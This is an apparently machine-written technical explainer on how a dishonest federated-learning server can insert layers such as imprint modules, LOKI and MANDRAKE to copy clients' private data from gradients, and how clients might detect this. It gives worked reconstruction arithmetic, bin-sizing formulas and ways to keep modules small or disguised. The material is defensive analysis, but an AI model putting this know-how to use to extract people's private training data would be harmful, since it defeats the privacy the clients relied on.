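# Detecting malicious modules that a parameter server inserts into a federated learning model

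## Federated learning and the server that supplies the model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central computer, called the parameter server or simply the server, sends a model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own private data and sends back only the resulting changes, which the server combines into a better model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) developed the approach at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since people's photos and typed text are good training material but too sensitive to upload. Hospitals have also used it. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of banks that want a joint fraud detector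 without pooling their transaction records.

Federated learning keeps a client's data private only if the model changes the client returns don't reveal that data. A dishonest server can put extra layers in front of the model so that the changes contain near-exact copies of the data. But the client has the altered model on its own machine before it returns anything, so it has a chance to notice the extra layers.

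### One training round

A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers. In a fully connected (or linear) layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant called the bias. The whole layer computes *y = Wx + b*, where *x* is the input, *W* the table of weights and *b* the list of biases. A simple non-linear function usually follows, often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if an output computes an image's average brightness by weighting every pixel equally, and its bias is −0.5, then after ReLU it is zero for images with an average brightness of 0.5 or less and positive for brighter ones.

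A model's architecture is its set of layers, with their shapes, their order and the operations between them. Its parameters are the numerical weights and biases in those layers. Anyone who knows the architecture can calculate the number of parameters. For example, one of McMahan and colleagues' test networks takes 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and passes them through two layers of 200 units each to ten outputs. It has 784 × 200 + 200 parameters in the first layer, 200 × 200 + 200 in the second and 200 × 10 + 10 in the last, or 199,210 in all.

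To train, a client runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function and computes the gradient. The gradient has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. The gradient for the digit network therefore has 199,210 entries, and whoever designs the model determines what they measure.

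In each round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, the one that all of them are meant to be training. They train it locally and return their updates, the server combines these, and the next round begins. McMahan and colleagues described two schemes. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) each client computes a single gradient, and the server takes the step:

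$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the parameters in round $t$, $g_k$ for the average gradient over client $k$'s $n_k$ examples, $n$ for the number of examples across all participating clients, and $\eta$ for the step size. In FedAvg (federated averaging) each client takes several steps by itself and returns the parameters it ends up with, $w^k_{t+1}$, which the server averages:

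$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it sends its updated parameters to the server. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds this way, which saves a lot of time when slow phone uploads are the bottleneck. With FedAvg, the server can still get information about the client's gradients. It can subtract the parameters it sent from those it gets back, which gives the sum of the client's steps.

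### What an update gives away

Some updates directly reveal part of a client's data. If a text model has a separate parameter for each word in its vocabulary, a client's gradient is non-zero only for words that the client typed, as McMahan and colleagues had already pointed out. In other models, an attacker has to search for the data by starting from random noise, computing the gradient that this dummy input would produce, and adjusting the dummy until its gradient matches the one the client sent. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) used this method to recover recognisable images from the gradients of deep networks, including a few from a batch of 100, though most of that batch stayed unrecognisable.

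Researchers disagree about how much such a search threatens real systems. Geiping and colleagues could still reconstruct a single image after 100 local steps. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that training with several local steps resists the search in practice, and derived an error bound that grows with the square root of both batch size and image resolution. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Geiping and colleagues ran their multi-step tests on an untrained network, and gradients from a trained network tend to resemble one another, which makes them harder to tell apart. Still, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) cautions in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* against assuming that the exchanged data or the finished model is anonymous.

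Recovering training examples from an update is usually called gradient inversion, but terminology varies. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses "data reconstruction" for all attacks that recover inputs. It divides them into model inversion, which works from the parameters of the global model, and gradient-based reconstruction, which works from the clients' updates. NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) uses "model inversion" more narrowly, for attacks that produce representatives of a class, which are images that resemble the training data without being any particular item in it, though the same taxonomy also lists work by Haim and colleagues, who did recover training examples from a finished classifier. Membership inference is a different and weaker attack that determines only whether a given record was in the training set.

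This distinction matters for detection because a server that alters the model to make gradient inversion easier must first send the altered model to the client, whereas an attacker who works from the finished model may never interact with the client.

### What secure aggregation covers

The best-known protection for updates is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates and nothing else about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that hides each update with random masks, which cancel when the server adds the updates together. Suppose one client holds the number 5 and another holds 9, and they privately agree on the random number 40. The first adds 40 and sends 45, and the second subtracts 40 and sends −31. The server learns nothing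 useful from either message alone, but the two add up to 14, the correct sum. With more clients, every pair shares its own mask. The real protocol does the arithmetic modulo a large number, so that each masked value looks uniformly random, and it still works if up to a third of the phones drop out midway. In the text-model example, the server would learn that somebody typed a certain word, but not who.

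All of this concerns the updates that phones send back to the server. Bonawitz and colleagues considered a server that follows the protocol but studies what it receives, one that lies about which phones have dropped out, and one that also reads the memory of some phones. They left arbitrarily malicious servers to a fuller version of the paper. None of the three servers they considered tampers with the model it sends to the phones.

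*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. Secure aggregation assumes that nobody else controls what the clients put into the sum, but in federated learning the server controls it indirectly, because clients compute their updates from parameters the server supplies. In one of the paper's attacks, the server sends the honest model to a single target and sends every other client parameters that force a gradient of zero. The sum then equals the target's update, regardless of the number of clients or the quality of the cryptography.

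The server can also recover private data without singling out a user. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) designed the imprint module, a set of layers inserted into the model that makes individual examples recoverable even from a large sum of updates. They argue that secure aggregation then provides only "secure shuffling", because the server gets the private image but doesn't learn whose it is unless the image itself reveals that.

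Newer systems shift some of the trust into hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor where a program runs without the machine's operator being able to read or alter it, and outsiders can verify which program it is. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a design in which phones upload encrypted data that the server can decrypt only for a fixed set of computations the device has approved. The gradient computation can then move from the phone to the protected hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports a production deployment that can run model training written in ordinary Python. A client of such a system has much less need to inspect models, because it no longer trains them. Other systems use the hardware more narrowly. In Meta's Papaya, the protected hardware only aggregates the updates and phones still compute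 the gradients, so the model sent to phones is no better protected than under secure aggregation.

### Honest-but-curious and malicious servers

Most research on gradient inversion assumes an honest-but-curious server. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) defines this as a server that may try to reconstruct data from the updates it legitimately receives, but does not modify the model, the loss function or the training procedure, or interfere with the client's software. A malicious (or active) server alters what it sends.

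Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to assume a malicious server. Yue and colleagues consider a fully compromised server a strong and somewhat unrealistic threat, since companies usually run their servers in controlled environments. Fowl and colleagues find it contrived to assume that a server that wants users' data would restrain itself. They also describe a case that requires no break-in. Some federated learning services let outside organisations train their own models on other people's devices. These customers can choose the architecture and the parameters but cannot change the code on the devices, so they can attack only by supplying a doctored model. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) add rogue employees as possible attackers. They also note that the server chooses who takes part in each round, so it can send a doctored model to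 one person once and train honestly with everyone else.

A malicious server can alter the architecture or the weights. Adding a layer at the front of the digit network changes the parameter count from 199,210, which a client who knows the right number can detect. Changing the values of existing weights leaves the count the same. Boenisch and colleagues' "trap weights" attack changes only the parameters, mainly by rescaling parts of a weight matrix. Whether an attack requires a change to the architecture depends on the model, however. If the agreed network already begins with a large linear layer, the server can carry out Fowl and colleagues' attack by changing only the weights. Altering the architecture is more reliable for the attacker. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, batch size, image resolution, training state and the use of FedAvg did not affect attacks that modify the architecture,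 while attacks on the parameters alone remained sensitive to resolution, training state and the type of network.

### The warning of 2020

Geiping and colleagues excluded malicious servers from their main experiments and explained why in an appendix. They wrote that reconstructing a user's data becomes "nearly trivial" if the server can change the architecture. They had proved that when an update comes from one example, the input to a fully connected layer can be computed directly from the gradient, so the server could put such a layer first. It could also connect the input directly to the end of the network, or use reversible blocks, whose inputs can be computed from their outputs. If it gave each example in a batch its own weights or sub-model, it could recover a batch of any size. They concluded that where servers can make such changes, the user, or a provider the user trusts, would have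 to vet every incoming model, by hand or by program.

Much of the later literature assumes that clients already vet the models they receive. Guo and colleagues call attacks by a malicious server easily detectable and therefore impractical, and advise clients to check each received model for malicious changes. *TIGER* (2026) and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) exclude malicious servers on the more cautious ground that clients may discover the tampering if they audit the model. That argument depends on whether clients do audit it and how well the audit works. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) observe that detectability has received little study, largely because the early attacks looked so easy to spot. They themselves call inserted layers easy to spot because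 the participants agree on the architecture beforehand. Fowl and colleagues, however, assume that the server defines the architecture, so there may be no agreed version to compare with.

### Measuring a check

A claim that tampering is detectable means little without two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of tampered models that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of untampered models that it flags. If a check flags 95 of 100 tampered models and 2 of 100 untampered ones, its true positive rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 2%.

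Even a check that wrongly flags only 2% of honest models can produce mostly false alarms. A phone that takes part in three rounds a day receives about 1,100 models a year. If one of them is tampered with, the check will probably catch it, but it will also raise about 22 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 24 is real. Some checks flag single layers rather than whole models. If such a check has a 2% false positive rate per layer, and errors are independent across a network's 50 layers, it will flag at least one layer in about 64% of honest models.

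A client that accepts a tampered model exposes its data to the server and cannot take back the update it sent. This is worse than wrongly refusing an untampered model, which only makes the client miss a round of training.

Carletti and colleagues assume that the client knows the model's architecture, has private data to run through the model, can examine its own update before sending it, and keeps a copy of the model it last trained. The client cannot see what the server sent to other clients, but an outside auditor with access to several clients might be able to.

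## How an inserted module copies private data, and how large it must be

An inserted module can copy private data using only a standard linear layer followed by a ReLU. This is enough because the gradient of a linear layer contains the layer's input, and a server that sets the weights and biases can keep the inputs of different examples separate. The number of examples to be separated determines how many weights the module needs, and therefore whether a client can notice the module from its size.

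### Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

Each output, or unit, of a linear layer has its own row of weights and its own bias. Unit $i$ computes $y_i = W_i \cdot x + b_i$. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss changes as $y_i$ rises. A small increase in the bias raises $y_i$ by the same amount, so the bias gradient is simply $g_i$. A small increase in the weight on pixel $j$ raises $y_i$ by that amount times the pixel's value $x_j$, so the gradient for that weight is $g_i x_j$. For the whole row:

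$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = g_i\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = g_i$$

The weight gradient is the input $x$ multiplied by the bias gradient $g_i$, so dividing the weight gradient by $g_i$ returns $x$ exactly, as long as $g_i$ is not zero. If an image has the four pixels (0.2, 0.4, 0.0, 0.2) and $g_i$ is 2, the client reports a weight gradient of (0.4, 0.8, 0.0, 0.4) and a bias gradient of 2, and the server recovers the image with one division. This method, which researchers call linear layer leakage, works equally well on text or tables of numbers because the server doesn't need to search or know what a plausible image looks like.

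A batch of several examples spoils this. The client averages the gradients of all its examples, and the division then gives

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial W_i}{\partial L/\partial b_i} = \frac{\sum_t g_{i,t}\, x_t}{\sum_t g_{i,t}}$$

where $t$ runs over the examples. (The averaging factor appears above and below the line and cancels.) This is a mixture of the inputs. Its coefficients add up to one, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, point out that some of them can be negative, because the $g$ values can differ in sign. The mixture can therefore contain impossible values, such as a pixel brighter than white.

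The server can use the ReLU to isolate single examples. When an example leaves a unit at or below zero, the ReLU outputs zero and small changes to that unit have no effect on the loss, so $g$ is zero and the example adds nothing to either sum. If only one example in the batch pushes a unit above zero, the division returns that example without mixing in the others. The server must arrange this for as many examples as possible, in a batch it has never seen.

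The division recovers the layer's input, so the layer's position matters. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture, and have linear layers only near the end. Carletti and colleagues note that a linear layer placed after non-linear ones reveals those layers' output, from which the original picture is much harder to work out. An attacker therefore has a reason to put a new linear layer at the very front. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, consider such a front layer non-standard enough to raise a client's suspicion, and designed their attack to avoid it.

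### Sorting examples into bins

Fowl and colleagues separate the examples by sorting them. In their imprint module, every row of the first linear layer measures the same quantity, such as average brightness. For an image with $m$ pixels, each weight is then $1/m$. Only the biases differ between rows. Unit $i$ has the bias $-c_i$, with cut-offs $c_1 < c_2 < \dots < c_k$, so its output is above zero only for images brighter than $c_i$. A dark image activates the first few units, and a very bright one activates nearly all of them.

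The range between one cut-off and the next is a bin. An image in bin $i$ activates unit $i$ and all the units before it, but not unit $i+1$. Any image brighter than $c_{i+1}$ activates both unit $i$ and unit $i+1$, and contributes the same amount to each. Subtracting one row's gradient from the other removes all these brighter images and leaves only the contents of bin $i$:

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial W_i - \partial L/\partial W_{i+1}}{\partial L/\partial b_i - \partial L/\partial b_{i+1}} = x \quad \text{if } x \text{ is alone in bin } i$$

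The subtraction works only if a given image has the same $g$ in both rows. Fowl and colleagues ensure this by following the module with either an average over its units or a second linear layer that gives every unit identical connections, so every unit affects the rest of the network in the same way. The basic design therefore has repeated weights in two places and biases in a regular sequence. A client can test for repeated rows and sorted biases, although a careful server can disguise both.

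To catch as many single images as possible, the server sets the cut-offs so that each bin receives the same share of images. It only needs to know how brightness is distributed among the clients' images. If $F(c)$ is the share of images with a brightness below $c$, the cut-offs are $c_i = F^{-1}(i/k)$. Fowl and colleagues estimated $F$ closely from 0.1% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also found that the module works with measurements other than brightness, such as those made with random weights or a cosine wave that picks up one spatial frequency. A client who looks only for rows of equal numbers would miss these versions.

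### Three images worked by hand

Suppose a client has a batch of three images with four pixels each, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

- A = (0.2, 0.4, 0.0, 0.2), average brightness 0.2
- B = (0.4, 1.0, 0.8, 0.2), average brightness 0.6
- C = (1.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8), average brightness 0.8

The server has inserted four units. Each has the weights (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and their biases are 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75. Let $g$ be 2 for image A, −1 for B and 4 for C. These numbers depend on the rest of the network and the server doesn't know them. Adding up the contributions gives the client's update:

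| Unit | Cut-off | Activated by | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A, B, C | (4.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.4) | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | B, C | (3.6, 1.4, 2.4, 3.0) | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | B, C | (3.6, 1.4, 2.4, 3.0) | 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 | C | (4.0, 2.4, 3.2, 3.2) | 4 |

Dividing within a single row mostly fails. Unit 2 gives (1.2, 0.47, 0.8, 1.0), a mixture of B and C whose first pixel is brighter than white. The differences between rows do better:

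- Unit 1 minus unit 2 is (0.4, 0.8, 0.0, 0.4) for the weights and 2 for the bias. Dividing gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.0, 0.2), which is A.
- Unit 2 minus unit 3 is zero throughout, so the server learns that no image had a brightness between 0.25 and 0.5.
- Unit 3 minus unit 4 is (−0.4, −1.0, −0.8, −0.2) for the weights and −1 for the bias. Dividing gives (0.4, 1.0, 0.8, 0.2), which is B.
- Unit 4 has no brighter neighbour to subtract. Dividing its own gradients gives (1.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8), which is C.

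The server has all three images. A fourth image with a brightness of 0.7 would have been in the same bin as B, and the third subtraction would have produced a mixture of the two images.

Fowl and colleagues argue that the leak is hard to find by searching the gradient for one's own data, because the data appear only after the subtraction. In this example, that is true of the first three rows, but the fourth is C multiplied by 4. In any batch where the brightest image is alone in its bin, one row will likewise be a scaled copy of that image.

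### How many examples a module exposes

An example is exposed if no other example shares its bin. With $k$ equally likely bins, each of the other $n-1$ examples misses a given bin with probability $1 - 1/k$. If the examples are independent of one another, the expected share of the batch that the server recovers is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-n/k}$$

For 64 examples and 128 bins, the formula gives 61%, or 39 images. With 256 bins, it gives 78%. The approximation on the right depends only on the ratio of examples to bins, so four bins per example give about 78% for any large batch.

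In *The Resource Problem of Using Linear Layer Leakage Attack in Federated Learning*, Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues (2023) measured almost exactly this share. They gave the imprint module four bins per image and ran it on the summed updates of 100 clients with 64 images each. It exposed 77.1% of the images in CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs), 77.7% in Tiny ImageNet (reduced versions of ImageNet pictures) and 75.1% in MNIST (handwritten digits). With 1,000 clients, it exposed 48,992 of 64,000 Tiny ImageNet images (76.5%).

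The formula in the original paper gives lower figures. Proposition 1 of Fowl and colleagues is a long sum over the possible ways of filling the bins. Apart from a correction of less than one percentage point at these sizes, for examples that fall below the lowest cut-off, it simplifies to an expected share of

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{(n+k-1)(n+k-2)}$$

This comes to 45% for 64 examples in 128 bins and 64% in 256 bins. The two formulas differ in which outcomes they treat as equally likely. With two images and two bins, the bins can hold two and none, one and one, or none and two. The proof of Proposition 1 gives these three patterns the same probability, so the images would be separated one time in three. But the middle pattern can happen in two ways, with the first image in the left bin or in the right one, while each of the others can happen in only one. Two independent images therefore land in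 different bins half the time. Since the proof assumes independent examples and equal bins, the simpler formula is correct, and Proposition 1 understates how well the attack works.

| Bins for 64 examples | Bins per example | Share exposed, independent examples | Share exposed, all patterns equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 25% |
| 128 | 2 | 61% | 45% |
| 256 | 4 | 78% | 64% |
| 640 | 10 | 91% | 83% |

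Several papers use the lower figures. Fowl and colleagues used their formula to calculate that 156 bins expose just over half of a batch of 64, whereas treating the examples as independent gives 67%. Guo and colleagues reprint the proposition unchanged. Gong and colleagues also adopt it, and report that their measured recovery rates differ from it by only 3.5% on average. That is hard to reconcile with the 75–78% that Zhao and colleagues measured at four bins per image, possibly because Gong and colleagues set their cut-offs by assuming normally distributed inputs. Where real data cluster, some bins fill up while others stay empty, and the yield drops below that of equal bins. The two formulas also nearly agree when bins far outnumber examples, so a test in that range would not show which is right.

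The share of examples the server recovers depends mostly on the ratio of bins to examples. It falls gradually as the batch grows, from 37% when the two numbers are equal to about 14% when there are twice as many examples as bins. *Aegis* (2026), which proposes a defence for medical data, recognises that this ratio matters most but wrongly holds that linear layer leakage works only while the batch is no larger than the number of bins. Gong and colleagues describe four bins per example as optimal, but no ratio is ideal, because more bins always expose more examples. Going from four to ten bins per example makes the module two and a half times as large and raises the share recovered only from 78% to 91%.

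These figures count only perfect copies, and a server may learn more. Fowl and colleagues observe that a mixture of two images often still contains something identifiable. Gong and colleagues use a second linear layer to separate examples that the first left mixed, and calculate that two layers of 1,024 units would recover over 80% of a batch of 384.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found a more powerful method, which they call peeling. After recovering an example, the server uses its own copy of the model to compute the gradient that the example produced, then subtracts it from the update. If two examples had activated a unit, that unit's gradient now comes from only one of them, which the server can recover and subtract in turn. In a network with 1,000 units in its first layer, they recovered 98% of a batch of 300 this way, whereas sorting the same batch into 1,000 equal bins would yield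 74%. Peeling can't separate images that share a bin in the basic imprint module, because they activate exactly the same units. It needs rows that measure different things. This is a bigger problem for clients than the higher yield, because a server that uses such rows no longer has to send the repeated weights that make the basic module conspicuous.

### What the first imprint modules recovered

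Fowl and colleagues placed a module with 128 bins in front of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11.7 million weights, and gave it a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs. The server recovered most of them almost perfectly. They counted an image as identified if the reconstruction was closer to it than to any other image of its class in a reference set. The server identified between 66% and 80% of the batch, depending on which quantity the rows measured and how well the assumed distribution fitted it. This is somewhat more than the 61% that the formula predicts for perfect copies, but the measure can also count imperfect copies, and single batches vary by several images either way. When they ran the search method of Geiping and colleagues on an honest ResNet-18 with the same batch, it identified 6%.

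They also tested text, using 512 bins and 128 passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The server recovered 110 of the 128 passages word for word, ten more than the formula predicts. The module sat directly after the layer that turns tokens into numbers and took in the whole passage at once. Fowl and colleagues concede that this is an openly malicious change of architecture, because the ordinary linear layers of a transformer, the usual type of language model, handle each token separately.

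A third experiment aimed to recover a single image. The server needs only two rows for this, because subtracting one from the other gives it one narrow bin. It sets the bin's width so that on average one image per batch falls into it. Fowl and colleagues recovered one photograph of a minibus from an update averaged over 16,384 images, and the copy was exact to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

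They put the success rate of this one-shot attack at one image in every four batches. That figure comes from the same counting as Proposition 1. If each of $n$ independent examples falls into a bin with probability $1/n$, the chance that exactly one does is $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$. *QBI* (Nowak, Bott and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula for a related attack. The chance falls toward 36.8% as the batch grows, so the server can expect an image from more than one batch in three, whatever the batch size.

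FedAvg is harder to attack because a client's weights shift with every local step, so subtracting neighbouring rows no longer exactly cancels the contributions of other images. Fowl and colleagues proposed a variant in which each unit stops responding above an upper limit as well as below its cut-off. Each image then produces a gradient in only one unit, so the server doesn't need to subtract rows. The variant identified 70% of the 64 photographs when they were divided over eight local steps. It needs a different activation function from the usual ReLU, which gives a client another departure from the agreed model to detect.

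### LOKI: separating the clients inside the sum

Under secure aggregation, all clients' images share the same bins, so with 100 clients and 64 images each, the module has to separate 6,400 images. Under FedSGD, the server can add bins in proportion to the number of images. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that adding bins stops working under FedAvg. Narrower bins require larger weights in Fowl and colleagues' variant, and a tiny update added to a very large weight is lost to rounding. The variant exposed 8% of the images with 15 clients and less than 1% with 30.

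The LOKI attack inserts a convolutional layer followed by two linear layers. A convolutional filter with a single 1 in its centre and zeros elsewhere passes one colour channel through unchanged, so three filters can pass a complete colour image. For 100 clients, the server creates 300 filters. In the first client's model, filters 1 to 3 pass the image through and the rest output zero. In the second client's model, filters 4 to 6 pass the image through, and so on.

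The gradient of a weight is $g$ times the input to that weight, so weights connected to a silent filter have a gradient of zero. Each client's images therefore produce nonzero gradients only in that client's own block of the first linear layer. Secure aggregation still adds the updates correctly, but the blocks don't overlap, so the server can read each client's values from the sum. For example, updates of (5, 0) and (0, 9) add up to (5, 9), which contains both original numbers. The server also learns which client each value came from, which it could not learn with the imprint module.

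The biases don't separate in this way, because each unit has only one, which all clients share, so LOKI doesn't use them. Instead, the server takes the difference between two rows of weight gradients and rescales it so that the largest value is 1. If the brightest pixel in the original was 0.78, the copy is somewhat too bright but otherwise correct.

In a single FedAvg round with 100 clients, LOKI recovered 5,290 of 6,400 CIFAR-100 images (83%), 81% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 77% of the MNIST digits. Tuning one scaling factor raised the CIFAR-100 rate to 85% in a separate test on ten clients. The rates for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet exceed the 78% that four bins per image would normally give. With the same scaling factor, the first image to activate a unit changes the unit's weights so much that images in later steps no longer activate it. An image that would have collided with a later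 one can therefore still be recovered.

These results assume the server knows how bright the clients' images are. If it doesn't, it can start with a guess and refine that guess using the images it recovers. On medical scans that differed from client to client, Zhao and colleagues recovered between 51% and 62% more images in the second round than in the first. A server that lacks this information therefore has a reason to send the module more than once, which gives clients more than one chance to detect it.

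Sending each client a different model risks detection, because clients who compare their models will find the differences. LOKI also works if every client gets the same filters, but the server then recovers slightly fewer images, can no longer match them to clients, and needs a module as large as Fowl and colleagues'.

### The price in size

The size of an update limits how many images it can contain. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so each copy takes up 3,072 entries of the gradient and needs 3,072 weights in the first layer. For 6,400 images at four bins each, that layer has 25,600 units and 78.6 million weights. The model behind it takes an image as input, so a second linear layer has to turn the 25,600 units back into 3,072 numbers, which requires another 78.6 million weights. The two layers add 157.3 million weights in total, 13.46 times as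 many as ResNet-18 has.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the added size for several kinds of image, always with 64 images per client and four bins per image:

| Images | Imprint module, 100 clients | Imprint module, 1,000 clients | Sparse design, 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 153 MB | 1,532 MB | 4.6 MB |
| CIFAR-100, 32 × 32, colour | 600 MB | 6,001 MB | 18.3 MB |
| Tiny ImageNet, 64 × 64, colour | 2,400 MB | 24,001 MB | 72.4 MB |
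| ImageNet, 256 × 256, colour | 38,401 MB | 384,002 MB | 1,153 MB |

No phone could train a model with 384 GB of extra layers, and most clients would notice even 600 MB of them in front of a 45 MB network. The module also slows training. On an ordinary processor, computing one update for a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, took 2.1 seconds for a batch of 64. An imprint module for 100 clients added 1.4 seconds, and one for 1,000 clients added 21.9 seconds.

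The last column of the table shows the sparse design, MANDRAKE, which avoids most of this added size. It uses the same separate filters as LOKI. Almost all the weights a client receives are zero because they belong to other clients' blocks, so the server can send only the non-zero values and their positions. For 1,000 clients and images of 32 by 32 pixels, the download grows by 18.33 MB instead of about 6 GB, and the attack still exposes 77% of the images.

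The sparse module still adds 41% to the size of a ResNet-18 and 88% to that of a MobileNet v3, a network made for phones, though only 4% to the much larger VGG-11. The client also can't shorten its update by leaving out the zeros, because the random masks of secure aggregation cover every entry. With 100 clients, the module adds 18 MB to what a client downloads and 303 MB to what it uploads. With 1,000 clients, it adds about 3 GB to the upload. A client who overlooked the larger model could still notice the extra data traffic. The module also adds 6.5 seconds of computing time per batch with 1,000 clients.

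### Modules too small to notice

The very large module sizes all apply when a server tries to copy most of the data of many clients in one round. A server that can see a single client's update needs only 256 bins for a batch of 64. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the module's two linear layers then have 1.6 million weights in total, about 13% of the number in a ResNet-18. Larger images need more weights. Fowl and colleagues put a module with 128 bins in front of ResNet-18 for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. The module's first layer alone has 19.3 million weights, 1.65 times as many as the ResNet-18 itself. Their abstract calls such models "minimally modified", a description that does not fit this case well.

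It fits the one-shot attack better. Fowl and colleagues write that its two rows add only 1% to the parameters of a ResNet-18, but the true figure is somewhat higher. Two rows of 150,528 weights make 301,056, or 2.6% of 11.7 million, and even one row adds 1.3%. The module can feed its result back by adding the sum of its outputs to the next layer, which adds no weights. If a smaller picture is enough for the server, the module can first shrink the photograph to 56 by 56 pixels, which leaves 9,408 numbers, so two rows add only 0.16%.

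A limit on file size or memory would stop a server that tries to copy thousands of images at once, but it would not catch a module that copies a single image from about one batch in three. The server could keep using such a module for as long as training lasts, and could expect about 37 images over 100 batches. A client who knows the exact number of parameters has a better chance of detecting the module, because 301,056 extra weights change that number just as 157 million do.

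Sometimes the server can copy private data without adding a module. The digit network of McMahan and colleagues begins with a linear layer of 200 units. If the server fills that layer with binning weights, gives all 200 units identical connections to the next layer and collects a single gradient over 50 digits, it has four bins per digit and can expect to recover 78% of the digits. The parameter count stays at 199,210. Networks of this type can leak data even when the server does not tamper with the weights. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images from a network with 1,000 units in its first layer and ordinary random starting weights. The model the client receives then contains no trace of an attack.

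## Comparing the received architecture with the agreed one

A client that knows exactly which layers a model should have can find an inserted module of any size by comparing the layers it received with the layers the participants agreed on. It does not need to run the model or study its weights. This check takes less computation than any other a client can make, but the agreed list has to come from somewhere other than the server. Whether the client has such a list depends mostly on how it receives the model.

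### How the model reaches the client

In the simplest arrangement, the client already has the code that builds the network, and the server sends only weight values. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, uses this arrangement in its beginner tutorial, *Quickstart PyTorch*, where the client builds a small image classifier from its own code and then loads the values it received. PyTorch, the library that defines the network's layers, calls such a set of values a state dict. A state dict contains named tensors (arrays of numbers) but no instructions for using them, so the server can't add a layer just by sending more numbers.

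A server can also send a computation graph, a machine-readable description of every operation in the network and the order in which they run. The client then needs only a general-purpose program that can run any graph. In Google's system for phones, as its engineers described it in 2019, the server sends each phone a plan that contains a graph for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and instructions for selecting and batching the training data. If the server adds an imprint module to the graph, the phone runs the extra operations like any others. Fowl and colleagues had similar services in mind and cite libraries for web browsers and phones that the open-source group OpenMined released in 2020.

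In the most permissive arrangement, the client receives both the weights and the code. NVIDIA FLARE, a framework for organisations such as hospitals and banks, lets researchers bring their own code into a study. NVIDIA's *Identity Security* points out that they can do so even when every participating organisation trusts the FLARE software. FLIP, a platform from the London AI Centre, gives its users similar freedom. According to FLIP's *Federated Learning Nodes*, users may not control what happens on the server, for security reasons, but most of what they can adjust, including the architecture and the training loop, runs on the client. That rule protects the server, but a site that holds patient data needs some other way to find out what it is running.

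Flower can work like this too. According to Flower's description of the system, each site runs a permanent program, called a SuperNode, which starts short-lived project code whenever a training run needs it. The project code arrives as a bundle, which the server distributes when Flower runs inside FLARE, according to NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_opt.flower.applet module*. In the beginners' tutorial, the client and server programs take their network definition from the same file. A server that supplies the bundle can add a layer to this file, and the client will then build the altered network.

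### What loading functions reject

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that inserted layers fail even if clients take no precautions, because the standard functions for loading weights in PyTorch and TensorFlow compare the received weights with the client's own model. If the weights include a layer that the model lacks, these functions either raise an error or silently ignore the layer, so the module never runs.

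PyTorch's loading function behaves this way by default. Unless the programmer turns off its strict mode, the names in the state dict must match those in the client's model exactly, according to the function's description, which is reproduced in the documentation for Typhon, a package for atmospheric research. One of PyTorch's tests, included in Android's copy of the source code, checks that a single extra tensor in an otherwise correct state dict causes an error. The tutorial's client uses the default, so a server that sent it an imprint module would get an error instead of an update.

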